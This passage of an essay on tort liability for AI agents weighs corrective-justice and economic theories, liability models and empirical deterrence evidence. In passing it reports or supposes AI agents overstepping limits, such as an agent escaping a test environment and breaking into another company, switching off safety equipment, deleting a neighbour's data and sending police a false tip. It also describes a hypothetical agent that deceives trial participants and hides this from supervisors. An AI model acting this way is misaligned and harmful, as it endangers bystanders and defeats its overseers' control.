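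Strict liability may also be bad for some of the people it is meant to help. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that they lose out if the extra safety is worth less to them than the increased cost of insuring against injury. The objection is serious when the victims are customers, because they pay for the deployer's liability through higher prices. It matters less for the courier, who buys nothing from the deployer.

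### An agent as a kind of employee

None of these four theories depends on anything special about AI. Huberman's does, and it starts from an example by the legal scholar Ryan Abbott. A crane operator mistakes the drop-off point and lets a steel frame fall on a passer-by, who can sue for negligence. If a computer operates the crane and makes the same mistake, the passer-by has to look for a defect in a product instead. Huberman thinks the law should treat the two accidents alike, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

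1. An employee who does a job carelessly and hurts someone commits a wrong, and the employer is liable for it.
2. Someone who uses an AI agent for the same job gets the same service from it, and the agent has no purposes of its own.
3. Replacing the employee with a machine should not remove the liability.
4. Courts should therefore judge the agent's behaviour by the standard of a reasonable person and treat its failures as those of whoever deployed it.

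Huberman calls such machines "pure legal agents". They can make someone else liable, as employees can, but they have no legal personhood. Huberman accepts that this is a legal fiction. A court only has to decide whether a reasonable driver would have noticed the stop sign, not whether a self-driving car has a mind. Huberman compares this with playing chess against a computer, where it is easier to assume that the machine wants to win than to work through its code.

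This is still a theory of corrective justice, because it requires a wrong and attributes it to the defendant. In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) also compares AI systems to employees but argues from incentives. Suing an AI system cannot deter it, so liability has to fall on the people behind it, who can prevent accidents and insure against them.

Huberman's theory changes the question in the courier's case from whether the companies were careful to whether the agent was. If a reasonable caretaker who restarted the controls on a freezing night would have checked afterwards that the pavement was still warm, the agent fell short and the courier can recover, even though everyone behind the agent took care. If not, the courier gets nothing. Huberman explicitly rejects the view that there should be liability for every harm an agent causes. The theory therefore still requires fault, but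 the fault can be the agent's.

Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could apply this standard consistently. If an AI assistant that runs a smart home malfunctions and the house burns down, courts have no obvious group of people whose performance could be the baseline. In fields where people do similar work, the baseline may disappear as they start relying on AI. If nearly all doctors used the same diagnostic model, its error rate could never be worse than theirs. The heating agent is an easier case for now, because many buildings still have human caretakers.

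Ramakrishnan also thinks the agent's conduct is the wrong thing to judge. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer connected it to an unreliable database. The developer may have been careless even if the model relied on the database reasonably. This is a good reason to keep negligence claims alongside vicarious liability. But a negligence claim doesn't help the courier, because in the all-careful case the developer wasn't careless.

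The first of two further problems with Huberman's account is that it covers only risks characteristic of the agent's task. Huberman's example is a car that experiments with saving energy, starts its engine in a garage to charge its battery and kills a passenger with carbon monoxide. This death may fall outside the risks of driving. The courier's fall is an easier case, since controlling the heating was the agent's job. But careful companies are least likely to prevent the strangest failures, and Huberman's rule might leave the victims of those failures with nothing.

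The second problem is that the account doesn't specify which company should pay. Huberman uses "deployer" for either the user or the firms that make and supply the agent, and leaves the choice between them to policy considerations, including the efficient allocation of accident costs. Corrective justice can then establish that the courier is owed $200,000, but who owes it may depend partly on economic analysis.

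### Work that calls for human attention

Tilley (2022), in *Just Strict Liability*, argues that the wrong lies in the decision to rely on the machine. On this view, tort law exists to make people in a community take care of one another while they pursue their own goals. To take care, a person has to notice who is nearby, understand what they are likely to do, and change course in time to avoid hurting them. Dynamite can't do any of this, and Tilley thinks an algorithm can't either. People who hand such work to a machine give up their own ability to take care, and so they wrong anyone hurt as a result, even if using the machine was efficient and the risk was low.

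This would explain, without appealing to economic policy, why people who use explosives have long been strictly liable. Tilley distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that replaces one. Drivers whose cars help them drive can still pay attention to others, so negligence applies, but strict liability applies when a car drives itself because nobody is paying that attention.

In the courier's case, the agent replaced a caretaker who might have looked outside, seen the ice and salted it. The courier could recover even if the agent did as well as a reasonable caretaker. Tilley therefore gives a stronger answer than Huberman to the case in which everyone was careful.

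Tilley's theory seems to cover far too much. An ordinary timer can't care about anyone either, so if the heating cables had been on a timer that failed for some unforeseeable reason, Tilley's reasoning would seem to make the building's manager strictly liable. Tilley could reply that only some tasks call for attention to other people, but courts would then need a way to identify those tasks.

AI agents also weaken the claim that machines can't notice people and adapt to them. An agent connected to sensors could watch for ice all night while a caretaker slept. Tilley could reply that people owe one another human attention and not just good results, which may be true of nursing or teaching. But pedestrians mostly want not to fall, and it is hard to believe that a company wrongs them by switching to a system that makes falls rarer.

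### A shop's lost data

A broken hip is an easy case for any theory of tort law. AI agents can also cause losses like the one in the mock-jury experiment, where an agent erased an online shop's data while clearing space on a shared server. Suppose this time that everyone took reasonable care, and that the shop loses $100,000 because it can no longer tell who ordered what. The shop is a bystander, since it only shared a server with the agent's user.

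A reasonable technician would probably have checked whose files they were before deleting them, so the agent fell short of the standard in Huberman's theory. But Huberman limits the theory to machines with bodies, such as cars and surgical robots, that injure people or damage property. A software agent has no body, and it is unsettled whether lost data counts as damaged property. If the shop's loss is purely financial, a negligence claim against a human technician might fail. In that case the claim against the deployer would fail too, because vicarious liability only makes one party answer for a wrong committed by another.

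Vicarious liability could be easier to justify for a deliberate break-in than for a mistaken deletion. Ramakrishnan sees little conceptual difficulty with it when an AI agent does something that would be an intentional tort if a person did it, but objects to it in other AI cases. An agent hiring a hitman would be an example, and the agents' break-in at Hugging Face might be another.

Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care in negligence. Developers would have to take care not to release agents that cause financial or emotional harm by behaving much like a serious human wrongdoer, for example by defrauding a customer. This would help many people who suffer no physical injury. It wouldn't help the shop, because the developer took care and the agent made an honest mistake.

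Tilley's theory can cover this type of harm, since its examples include defamation by automated journalism and wrongful arrests based on facial recognition. It is harder to apply to this type of work. Programs have deleted old files automatically for decades, and few people would say that this called for human attention to a neighbour. If deletion counts because the neighbour's records were on the server, almost any software that handles other people's data would count too.

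Some supporters of corrective justice would accept that the shop has a weaker claim than the courier. On Ripstein's view, a claim requires interference with someone's body or property, so the law would first have to decide whether the shop's records are property. Keating's principle gives the shop a more direct argument, because the shop bears a cost of a service that others profit from.

### The case against special rules for AI

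Henderson (2026) argues in *Rethinking Robot Liability* that strict liability for every harm caused by AI would be a mistake because AI activities differ too much for one rule, existing doctrines can adapt, and no current theory of tort law could justify one system for AI and another for everything else.

The first objection is right, since an AI-enabled treadmill, in Henderson's example, is less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. A single strict rule might even penalize caution. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, notes that developers tend to write safety goals as absolute instructions, such as "do not crash". If any departure from the developer's intention counts as a malfunction, then every crash is a malfunction, however well the developer designed the system. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

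Many supporters of strict liability don't want it for all AI. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, favours making businesses pay for physical harm, but not for harm from financial and legal AI. An essay in Noema would apply strict liability to training and deploying advanced, poorly understood systems, as the law does to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the AI application and the harm.

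These proposals all need a way to sort one kind of AI from another. net.wars' *The railway and the balloon* reports a comparison that Veronica Paternolli and Ryan Calo used to raise this problem. Nineteenth-century American courts held balloonists strictly liable because nobody could control a balloon. Railways were far more disruptive but also more predictable, so they were liable only for negligence. The heating agent resembles both, since it is reliable on most nights but failed in a way that nobody predicted.

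*Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey 2020) supports Henderson's second objection, arguing that the detailed logs kept by modern machines often show who was at fault. An article in Lawfare likewise argues that negligence and product liability need only targeted adjustments for AI agents. Logs can help a victim of hidden carelessness, but not the courier in the case where everyone was careful.

Henderson would rely on tailored legislation for catastrophic risks and on insurance for most harms that aren't torts. But that leaves open who should buy the insurance. If the courier has to, the courier still pays for the risk, through premiums instead of a hospital bill. Calling the harm "non-tortious" also assumes an answer to the question that Epstein, Fletcher and the others asked.

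The third objection is the hardest to answer. If a human caretaker had restarted the controls, with the same unforeseeable result, the courier would have the same broken hip but no claim in negligence. It is hard to see why it should make a difference of $200,000 that software restarted them instead.

Epstein could reply that the caretaker's employer ought to pay as well. This is consistent, but it would replace much of modern negligence law. Huberman could also deny that there are two systems, since the agent and the caretaker have to meet the same standard. Tilley does treat them differently, but groups AI with dynamite. If Tilley's theory is sound, Henderson is wrong that no theory could support the difference. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence for AI developers, concedes that both tort law and ordinary moral thought are deeply divided about when justice favours strict liability.

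Keating's principle seems to offer the best reply, even if it is partly distributive. Under it, a business owes compensation when it profits from a risk on such a scale that it can expect some injuries and spread their cost. A firm that employed thousands of human caretakers would also owe compensation for unavoidable accidents, while someone who used an AI agent to heat a single path might not. The courier would therefore have a claim against a large building-management company without any special rule for AI.

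## How liability rules change a developer's choices

A developer decides how long to test a model, how much it may do without approval, who may use it, and what to tell users. Liability improves these decisions only if it falls on a company that can both prevent the harm and pay for it.

### Who can prevent which failure

No single company is the cheapest cost avoider for everything an AI agent might do.

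| Failure | Cheapest precaution | Who can usually take it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model tends to switch off safety equipment to meet a savings target | Better training and more testing | Developer |
| The agent commits the user to a large payment without asking | A spending limit or a request for confirmation | Deployer |
| The agent misreads a vague label or instruction | A clearer label or instruction | User |
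| The agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company | A more secure test environment | Developer |
| The agent deletes the only copy of a neighbour's data | A check before deletion, or a backup | Deployer or bystander |

Discussions of liability often focus on the developer because it makes the choices that others can't easily inspect or correct. The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch makes this argument in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), but adds that users matter too. A doctor who knows a diagnostic tool's error rate can check a doubtful result for a patient the developer never sees.

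The case for holding the developer responsible gets stronger as agents become more autonomous. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), operators can do less to prevent harm as a model's autonomy increases, or as the gap widens between what they know and what the developer knows. The think tank interface also favours shifting responsibility to developers once autonomy significantly limits a user's control.

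*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, by De Chiara, Manna and Singh, models the harm AI systems cause when they produce false output. It finds that operator liability can be desirable only if it leads operators to monitor the system, and that the best rule may change as the technology develops. A building manager who wouldn't monitor the system on a freezing night under any liability rule is therefore a poor choice of cheapest cost avoider.

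### Whether contracts can move the liability

If a lawmaker puts the loss on the wrong company, the companies might correct the mistake themselves. Suppose the law makes the deployer pay for falls, at an expected $50,000 a year, and the developer could remove the cause for $10,000 a year. The deployer could pay the developer $20,000 a year to do so, and both would be better off. According to the economist Ronald Coase's theorem, if bargaining costs nothing and everyone understands the risks, the parties will agree on the cheapest precautions wherever the law first places the loss.

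Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that this would work for AI. Experiments have not adequately confirmed the theorem, and bargaining is harder when systems are unpredictable, because a deployer can't negotiate a price for fixing a flaw that neither side knows about.

Existing contracts may even move liability away from the firms better able to prevent harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, claims in a model bill that leading developers routinely disclaim liability and shift it to deployers who have limited ability to test the model or guard against its flaws. The bill is advocacy, but the claim is plausible where a few developers sell to thousands of small businesses on standard terms. An academic writing in Fast Company Middle East argues that regulation, too, can determine which firm in the supply chain invests in safety and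 which waits for another to pay.

A contract between the developer and the deployer cannot take away the courier's claim, because the courier never signed it. If the law makes the developer liable, the courier can collect from the developer even if the deployer has promised to reimburse the developer. But a developer that expects full reimbursement has little reason to keep testing. Lawmakers who want to influence developers may therefore have to restrict reimbursement clauses as well as decide whom the courier can sue.

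### Making the manufacturer pay for what remains

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, designed a rule for accidents that involve a manufacturer, an operator and a bystander. They call it manufacturer residual liability. It works as follows:

1. If only the operator was careless, the operator pays.
2. If only the victim was careless, the victim bears the loss.
3. If both were careless, an ordinary negligence rule decides how much each of them bears.
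4. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays, even if nobody can show that the robot was defective.

If the developer counts as the manufacturer, it owes the courier $200,000 in the case where everyone was careful. Operators and victims have a reason to take care, since they can then pass any remaining loss to the manufacturer. The manufacturer bears that loss even if it was careful, so it has a reason to invest in safety research as long as the research costs less than the harm it prevents.

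In the model, doubling the manufacturer's research spending halves the expected harm. Suppose that spending $1 million would leave $16 million of expected harm.

| Research spending | Expected harm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | $16 million | $17 million |
| $2 million | $8 million | $10 million |
| $4 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| $8 million | $2 million | $10 million |

A manufacturer that pays for both research and harm will spend $4 million on research, which is also the best amount for society. In the paper's notation, it minimizes *r* + (*wz*/*r*)*pL*, where *r* is research spending, *w* and *z* are the operator's and victim's activity levels, *p* is the probability of an accident given how careful they are, and *L* is the loss. Total cost is lowest where (*wz*/*r*²)*pL* = 1, meaning that one more dollar of research would reduce expected harm by one dollar. The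 same condition applies to spending on care.

As under other forms of strict liability, the court doesn't have to know that $4 million is the right amount. Under negligence it would have to work this out, and nobody has done the research it would need.

Under this rule, careful operators owe nothing for accidents, so they use their robots too much, as Shavell's work on activity levels would lead one to expect. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to solve this by charging for use. If the $4 million of expected harm came equally from 10,000 buildings, the developer could add $400 a year to each building's fee, and managers who valued the agent too little to pay it would stop using it. Software makes this easier because it can record its own use. Operators would find it much harder to charge the manufacturer for bad code because they can't easily measure the code's quality. Guerra and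 colleagues place the residual loss on the manufacturer instead of the operator mainly for this reason.

The rule also shifts the job of finding evidence from victims to the manufacturer. Victims can recover damages without proving that the operator was careless, but the manufacturer saves money if it proves this, so it has a reason to build detailed logs into its products. Guerra and colleagues consider this an improvement, because manufacturers can gather such evidence more easily than victims.

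The rule looks less attractive in the scattered-fault case. The developer would use its logs to show that the manager had labelled the cables "aux 3". If the court decided that this was careless and the main cause of the fall, the manager would pay and the developer would owe nothing, even though its own manual left out an important warning. Guerra and colleagues would let victims use ordinary product liability when a robot malfunctions. That could help, but the courier would then have to argue about defects again.

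This rule sends the money to the victim, whereas Shavell's proposal has injurers pay the state. Guerra and colleagues say that sending it to the victim serves corrective justice and gives victims a reason to sue. The claim about corrective justice is the weaker of the two, because the manufacturer pays when nobody has been shown to be careless, and those are the cases in which corrective justice is least able to justify liability.

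The result about research also depends on how competitive the market is. Guerra and colleagues assume perfect competition, in which prices fall to the cost of supplying one more unit. A developer might not recover the fixed cost of research at such prices. *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?* (2024) instead examines a monopoly and finds that strict liability leads to the ideal amount of research only if the monopolist can charge each customer the most they would pay and a regulator sets output. *Which Liability Laws for Robots?* (Langlais and Li, 2025) models robots that can drive themselves or let a person drive, and finds that extensive use of strict liability is never the best choice.

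These models conflict because they make different assumptions about markets and precautions, and none describes the AI industry closely. Guerra and colleagues call their predictions conjectures, because no country has tried the rule. They also treat the manufacturer as a single company, so their model can't show how a developer and a deployer should share the remaining liability.

### Adapting negligence and product liability

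Herbosch's proposed adjustments to existing law depend on whether the injured person chose to rely on the agent. A client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool has made that choice, but a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car has not.

If clients understood a tool's limits, the law could leave the loss with them. They would then use such tools cautiously and buy better ones. But developers can't fully predict what their systems will do, so they can't fully inform clients either. Herbosch would therefore hold developers liable to the client, strictly for very complex systems, and reduce the damages if the client was careless.

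The cyclist can do little to avoid the car's mistakes, so Herbosch would allow a claim against both the developer and the deployer. He favours strict liability for developers but not for deployers, whose duty of care would grow with what they know about the system. This gives developers a reason to disclose flaws, because a deployer that has received a clear warning bears more of the responsibility. In the scattered-fault case, the developer's share would increase because its manual didn't explain how the model treated unclear names. Developers might respond by giving deployers too many warnings and then claiming to have informed them, so courts would have to decide whether a warning was specific enough to act on.

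Herbosch also worries about benefits that developers can't charge for. Suppose a self-driving car is worth $5 million to its buyers and saves other road users $4 million in accidents, but causes $7 million of harm itself. Society would gain $2 million, but under strict liability the developer would lose $2 million even before its other costs, so it would keep the car off the market. Reducing damages would solve this, but an injured cyclist would then be paying for everyone else's safety. Herbosch would rather keep strict liability and have society cover part of the cost through subsidies or insurance schemes. That is fairer to the cyclist, though a government would first have to estimate the $4 million benefit to other road users.

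Herbosch thinks an AI system can outperform people and still be unacceptable. For example, a doctor could be careless for using an outdated system that outperforms human doctors but is clearly worse than others the doctor could have used. Comparing AI systems with each other partly answers Ramakrishnan's concern that the human baseline will disappear once everyone relies on AI, as long as several different systems remain available.

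Herbosch proposes, among other changes, treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, for which liability is strict. This would have a good effect on developers, since they choose the data. But courts would often struggle to tell poor data from a model's ordinary limits.

Another change would borrow the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice. Suppose proper testing would have had a 40% chance of preventing the courier's fall. The courier gets nothing under the usual standard of proof, because the careless testing probably made no difference. The loss-of-chance rule would give the courier 40% of the loss, or $80,000. Over many such accidents, the developer would pay for about the share of harm that its carelessness caused, which is what economists want. Supporters of corrective justice will be less comfortable, because in most of these cases the victim would have been hurt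 anyway.

### When a company cannot pay

All these rules depend on the developer being able to pay. Suppose an AI agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm, an expected harm of $10 million. A $3 million safeguard that halved the chance would reduce the expected harm by $5 million, so the developer should buy it.

The calculation changes if a strictly liable developer can lose only $1 billion. It then expects to pay $1 million in damages without the safeguard and $500,000 with it. Because the safeguard costs $3 million and saves the developer only $500,000, the developer skips it, which is an example of the judgment-proof problem.

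| Most the developer can lose | Expected payment without safeguard | Expected payment with safeguard | Saving | Buys the $3 million safeguard? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | No |
| $6 billion | $6 million | $3 million | $3 million | Indifferent |
| $10 billion or more | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | Yes |

Raising damages from $10 billion to $50 billion wouldn't further deter a developer with $1 billion in assets, because it would lose $1 billion either way.

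Negligence can work somewhat better here. If a court excuses any developer that had the safeguard and holds any developer without it liable for the whole accident, buying the safeguard removes the entire expected payment instead of half. A developer with more than $3 billion to lose would then buy it. The $1 billion developer still wouldn't, and the advantage of negligence shrinks if victims must prove that the safeguard would have prevented the accident.

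AI companies differ widely in how much they can lose. A developer worth $1 trillion could, on paper, pay for a hundred $10 billion accidents. Character.AI, a platform for chatbot characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had faced several lawsuits from families who said their teenage children had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using the platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

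In a court filing, Character.AI said it could not support the business because of its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It is looking for a buyer under court supervision and will close the platform if it doesn't find one, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The case shows that an AI company with a large audience can run out of money while people are still suing it, though the filing doesn't show that the company took too little care because it expected to be unable to pay. Injured users usually have unsecured claims, and people with such claims often recover only part of what a bankrupt company owes them.

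Large companies have this problem too, because a company's market value is not cash and may collapse after a disaster that its own model caused. Some accidents that worry AI researchers would also cost far more than any company is worth. Legislators can require companies to insure against harm they couldn't pay for themselves, but no insurer can cover an unlimited loss.

### Charging more for ordinary accidents

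In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) study a developer that chooses how autonomous to make its product and how much to spend on safety. The product can cause ordinary accidents, which the developer can pay for, and an extreme accident, which it can't. Because the developer wouldn't bear the full cost of an extreme accident, it may make the product too autonomous. Chen and Hua show that courts can correct this by making the developer pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents.

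Suppose that giving the heating agent more autonomy would earn the developer $8 million but add $5 million of expected harm from ordinary accidents and $6 million from a disaster too large for the developer to pay for. Society would lose $3 million, but a developer that paid only for the ordinary accidents would gain $3 million and grant the extra autonomy. If courts made it pay $2.20 for each dollar of ordinary harm, it would expect to pay the full $11 million and would not grant the extra autonomy.

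The same charge can encourage research, depending on which risks the research reduces. If $1 million of research would halve both risks, it would prevent $5.5 million of expected harm and reduce the developer's payments by the same amount, so the developer would do it. If the research would halve only the risk of disaster, it would prevent $3 million of expected harm, but the developer would save nothing because the number of ordinary accidents would stay the same.

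Chen and Hua find that liability can produce the right amount of autonomy and research if the research reduces AI's risks in general, but not if the research targets extreme risk. In the later version of their paper, in The Economic Journal, they conclude that regulation limiting extreme risk can do better in that case. The result matters because research on preventing disasters may do little to reduce everyday mistakes.

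In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Hua (2024) reported to a seminar audience that the best level of liability for AI differs from the best level for human users, even when they cause identical losses. At $2.20 of liability per dollar of loss, the developer would owe $440,000 for the courier's fall, while a careless human caretaker's employer would owe $200,000 for the same broken hip. The economic reason for the difference is that the caretaker creates no risk of a disaster that nobody can pay for. That reason doesn't justify the difference under corrective justice, because the courier's loss is $200,000 in both cases.

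### Punitive damages for a near-catastrophe

Gabriel Weil would increase damages more selectively. His proposal, in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, applies when an AI system causes a harm that its developer can pay for, but the system could easily have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. The developer would pay compensation for the harm, plus punitive damages for the risk of the catastrophe.

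Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a drug with a significant risk of extreme side effects. When it has trouble recruiting people honestly, it manipulates people into taking part instead of telling its supervisors. A court can set damages for the harm to those participants. But a system that deceives people to reach its goal might do something far worse in another setting, and after a large enough disaster there may be nobody left who can pay.

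The developer with $1 billion to lose illustrates how a court might calculate the award. Without the safeguard, the developer creates $10 million of expected harm from the catastrophe but expects to pay only $1 million, a shortfall of $9 million. Suppose the same flaw has a 1-in-20 chance of first causing a $2 million accident that reveals the danger. If the court added $180 million to the compensation for that accident, the developer's expected payments would rise by one-twentieth of that amount, or $9 million, which covers the shortfall. If the $3 million safeguard halved the chance of both events, it would then save the developer slightly more than $5 million in expected payments, so the developer would buy it. The added $180 million is 90 times the harm from the accident, but the developer can pay it, and the court can impose it before any catastrophe happens.

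The method works only if warning accidents are much more common than catastrophes. If the smaller accident also had a 1-in-1,000 chance, the award would have to be $9 billion, and the developer couldn't pay. The court also needs a reasonable estimate of how likely the catastrophe was. If the court overestimated the risk tenfold, the award would be large enough to bankrupt the developer, and experts' estimates of the risks of advanced AI differ by more than a factor of ten.

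Weil's proposal could reward some research that Chen and Hua's charge on all ordinary accidents would not. If a developer had halved only the risk of catastrophe, a well-informed court could halve its estimate of that risk and reduce the award. But a court that looked only at how badly the system had behaved would probably miss the improvement.

Supporters of corrective justice have a more basic objection. The participants the system manipulated have suffered a wrong, and the developer may owe them $2 million. The other $180 million represents harm that other people might have suffered but didn't, so those people have no loss to repair. The participants have no better claim to that money than anyone else the system endangered. Giving it to them would be like making Waldron's careless driver pay Hurt for every pedestrian the driver narrowly missed.

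This objection has partial support in American law. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, while Weil's economic argument applies to any developer that creates an uninsurable risk. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation will be constitutional. The $180 million award is 90 times the compensation. In 2007 the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit.

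One compromise would send the extra money to the state or to a fund for AI safety. The developer would have the same incentive, and the victims wouldn't receive a windfall. But victims would have less reason to prove how bad the accident could have been, so they would need a share of the award or help with their legal costs. The payment would also effectively be a fine. A supporter of corrective justice could accept it as public regulation, but would probably ask why a court hearing a private dispute should set it.

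### What else developers might do

A developer can respond to liability in ways other than making its agents safer. In *Strict liability is gaining traction*, Kahn (2026) warns that strict liability might not work, could reduce open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

A developer's simplest response to liability is to keep a product off the market, which is a loss if the product would do more good than harm, like the self-driving car above. Critics also expect liability to favour large companies. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* argues that special penalties for AI will discourage people from using it and give well-resourced organisations an advantage over start-ups and nonprofits. Its examples include a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which raises different problems from accidents, but large companies can still spread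 legal costs over more customers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* accepts that liability would create barriers to entry but notes that some scholars expect a few firms to dominate the industry anyway. The judgment-proof problem favours small companies, which escape much of the liability that a large one would have to pay.

Developers might also withhold safety features if courts treated every failure of a feature as a malfunction. Geistfeld calls this the "perfection tax". He would have courts ask instead whether the feature was more dangerous than consumers expected after an adequate warning. That test works for customers, who can read the warning, but it wouldn't settle what the courier could expect, because nobody warns pedestrians about the software in the buildings they pass.

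Open release is harder to combine with strict liability. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run or modify the model without the developer's knowledge. The developer then can't charge a fee for each use, correct a flaw in every copy or keep logs to identify who was careless. Manufacturer residual liability depends on these tools. A developer that had to pay for all the harm people caused with its published models might stop publishing them.

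Whether that would be a loss depends on the model. Researchers and small companies benefit from open models, but so do people who want to attack computer networks. Kahn reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has warned of a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from increasingly powerful open-source models, though his company competes with them. Lawmakers could limit a publisher's liability to flaws present at release and make people who modify the model liable for their own changes. That rule would not settle who is liable when someone removes a safeguard that was easy to remove.

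Liability can also give developers a reason not to find out what their agents have done. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) model a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its dangers. A regulator can fine the firm only if there is proof of harm. If the regulator would allow a product whose dangers are unknown, discovering them could only lead to a fine, so the firm doesn't investigate. If the regulator would ban such a product, evidence could prevent the ban, but the firm still won't investigate if the fine is large enough to take all the profit. Competition makes each firm investigate less than a monopolist would, although several firms together may investigate more.

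Damages differ from these fines because injured people may sue whether or not the developer has investigated. Figueroa and colleagues cite earlier work by Shavell in which strict liability gives firms a reason to learn about risks. They study products that firms can't easily modify, such as asbestos, whereas a developer that finds a flaw in an AI model can often do something about it. The problem is therefore greatest when victims can't trace the harm to the developer without its help. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't at first.

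Incidents can remain unknown for months even when no one is trying to hide them. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and had tried to fill in US visa applications. Kahn writes that the company seems to have discovered the incidents only recently, by searching old logs, and that it told the governments involved months after the events. The White House then ordered leading AI companies to disclose all known incidents of this kind immediately. A company that expects to pay for every incident it finds has less reason to search its logs thoroughly.

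Weil's proposal would make this problem worse, because the accidents that reveal the greatest dangers would cost developers the most to admit. In the example above, the developer could quietly settle with its victims for $20 million, ten times their loss, and still save $162 million. A court might never learn about the accident, nor might other developers whose models had the same flaw. Punitive damages for near-catastrophes would therefore need a separate duty to report incidents, with penalties for silence large enough to outweigh the savings.

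Liability could lead a developer to enter its customers' markets to gain more control over how its model is used. If a developer is liable for what its model does in 10,000 buildings, it may not want to depend on a building-management company that holds back warnings until morning. It could run the service itself, set the alerts and keep the fees. One company would then be responsible for more of the precautions, and the courier would not be caught in a dispute between developer and deployer. But the deployer may know far more about boilers and frozen pavements than the developer does, and its customers would lose a supplier. A developer could also use liability to justify an expansion it wanted anyway.

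## Evidence that liability makes activities safer

The economic case for liability assumes that people take more care when they may have to pay for the harm they cause. Researchers can't assign tort systems at random, but legislatures sometimes change who has to pay for an accident and little else. If liability makes people more careful, injuries should rise where legislatures weaken liability.

### Road deaths under no-fault insurance

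By 1975, 16 American states had adopted no-fault motor insurance, under which a driver's own insurer pays for the driver's injuries, whoever caused the crash. In most no-fault states, an injured person can sue only if the injury is costly or serious enough. Careless drivers therefore face fewer claims.

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Most no-fault states made insurance compulsory when they limited lawsuits, and compulsory insurance might also change how people drive, so they compared no-fault states with states that required insurance but kept ordinary lawsuits. They found that limiting lawsuits raised road deaths by about 6%, equivalent to 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year nationwide.

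Their method accounts for lasting differences between states and for national trends, but not for local changes that may have made some states' roads more dangerous. When they looked only at a four-year window around each new law, which reduces this problem, the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant, though this may be because they had less data.

Earlier studies had reached conflicting results. Elisabeth Landes found in 1982 that no-fault laws increased deaths, but a repeat of her analysis with more years of data found the opposite, and other studies found no clear effect. Cohen and Dehejia point out that these studies didn't separate the effects of limiting lawsuits from those of compulsory insurance. The legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, writing in Jotwell in 2015, counted nearly a dozen studies and called the evidence mixed.

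Drivers also have a strong reason besides liability to be careful, because they can die in a crash. An AI developer runs no such risk when its agent lets a pavement freeze, so liability could influence developers more than it influences drivers.

### Doctors and the threat of a lawsuit

Research on medical malpractice gives less support to the idea that liability deters harm. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether doctors and hospitals provide better care when they face a greater risk of lawsuits. Most found no association between liability risk and quality of care.

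| What the studies measured | Studies | No association | Limited evidence, or an association in some analyses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results of obstetric care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety incidents | 12 | 7 | 5 |

A study can find no association because liability has no effect or because the data are too imprecise to show one. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review funded by a hospital association, stresses this difficulty. The review covers more than 100 pieces of evidence, and it too found mostly null results for quality of care. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial on Mello and colleagues' review, argues that grouping subtle legal changes with other measures of liability may have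 hidden real effects. It adds that doctors often misunderstand the law and don't respond to actual differences in their exposure to liability.

Even a doctor who understood the law perfectly would have little to fear from it. According to Engstrom, only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and one in six valid claims goes unpaid. If every successful patient recovered $200,000, the expected payment per negligent injury would be about $3,300. Insurance usually covers that payment, and premiums seldom depend on the doctor's own record. Many of the studies examine caps on damages for pain and suffering, which reduce only part of this small amount.

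Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, did find that preventable injuries in hospitals increased after states capped damages. In the working paper that Engstrom reviewed, they compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 states that didn't, and found increases of 10% to 15% in a broad range of injuries. The decline in safety was gradual and the extra mistakes usually weren't fatal, so studies that counted deaths soon after a reform could have missed it. Zabinski and Black acknowledge that another change in health care might have caused the increase.

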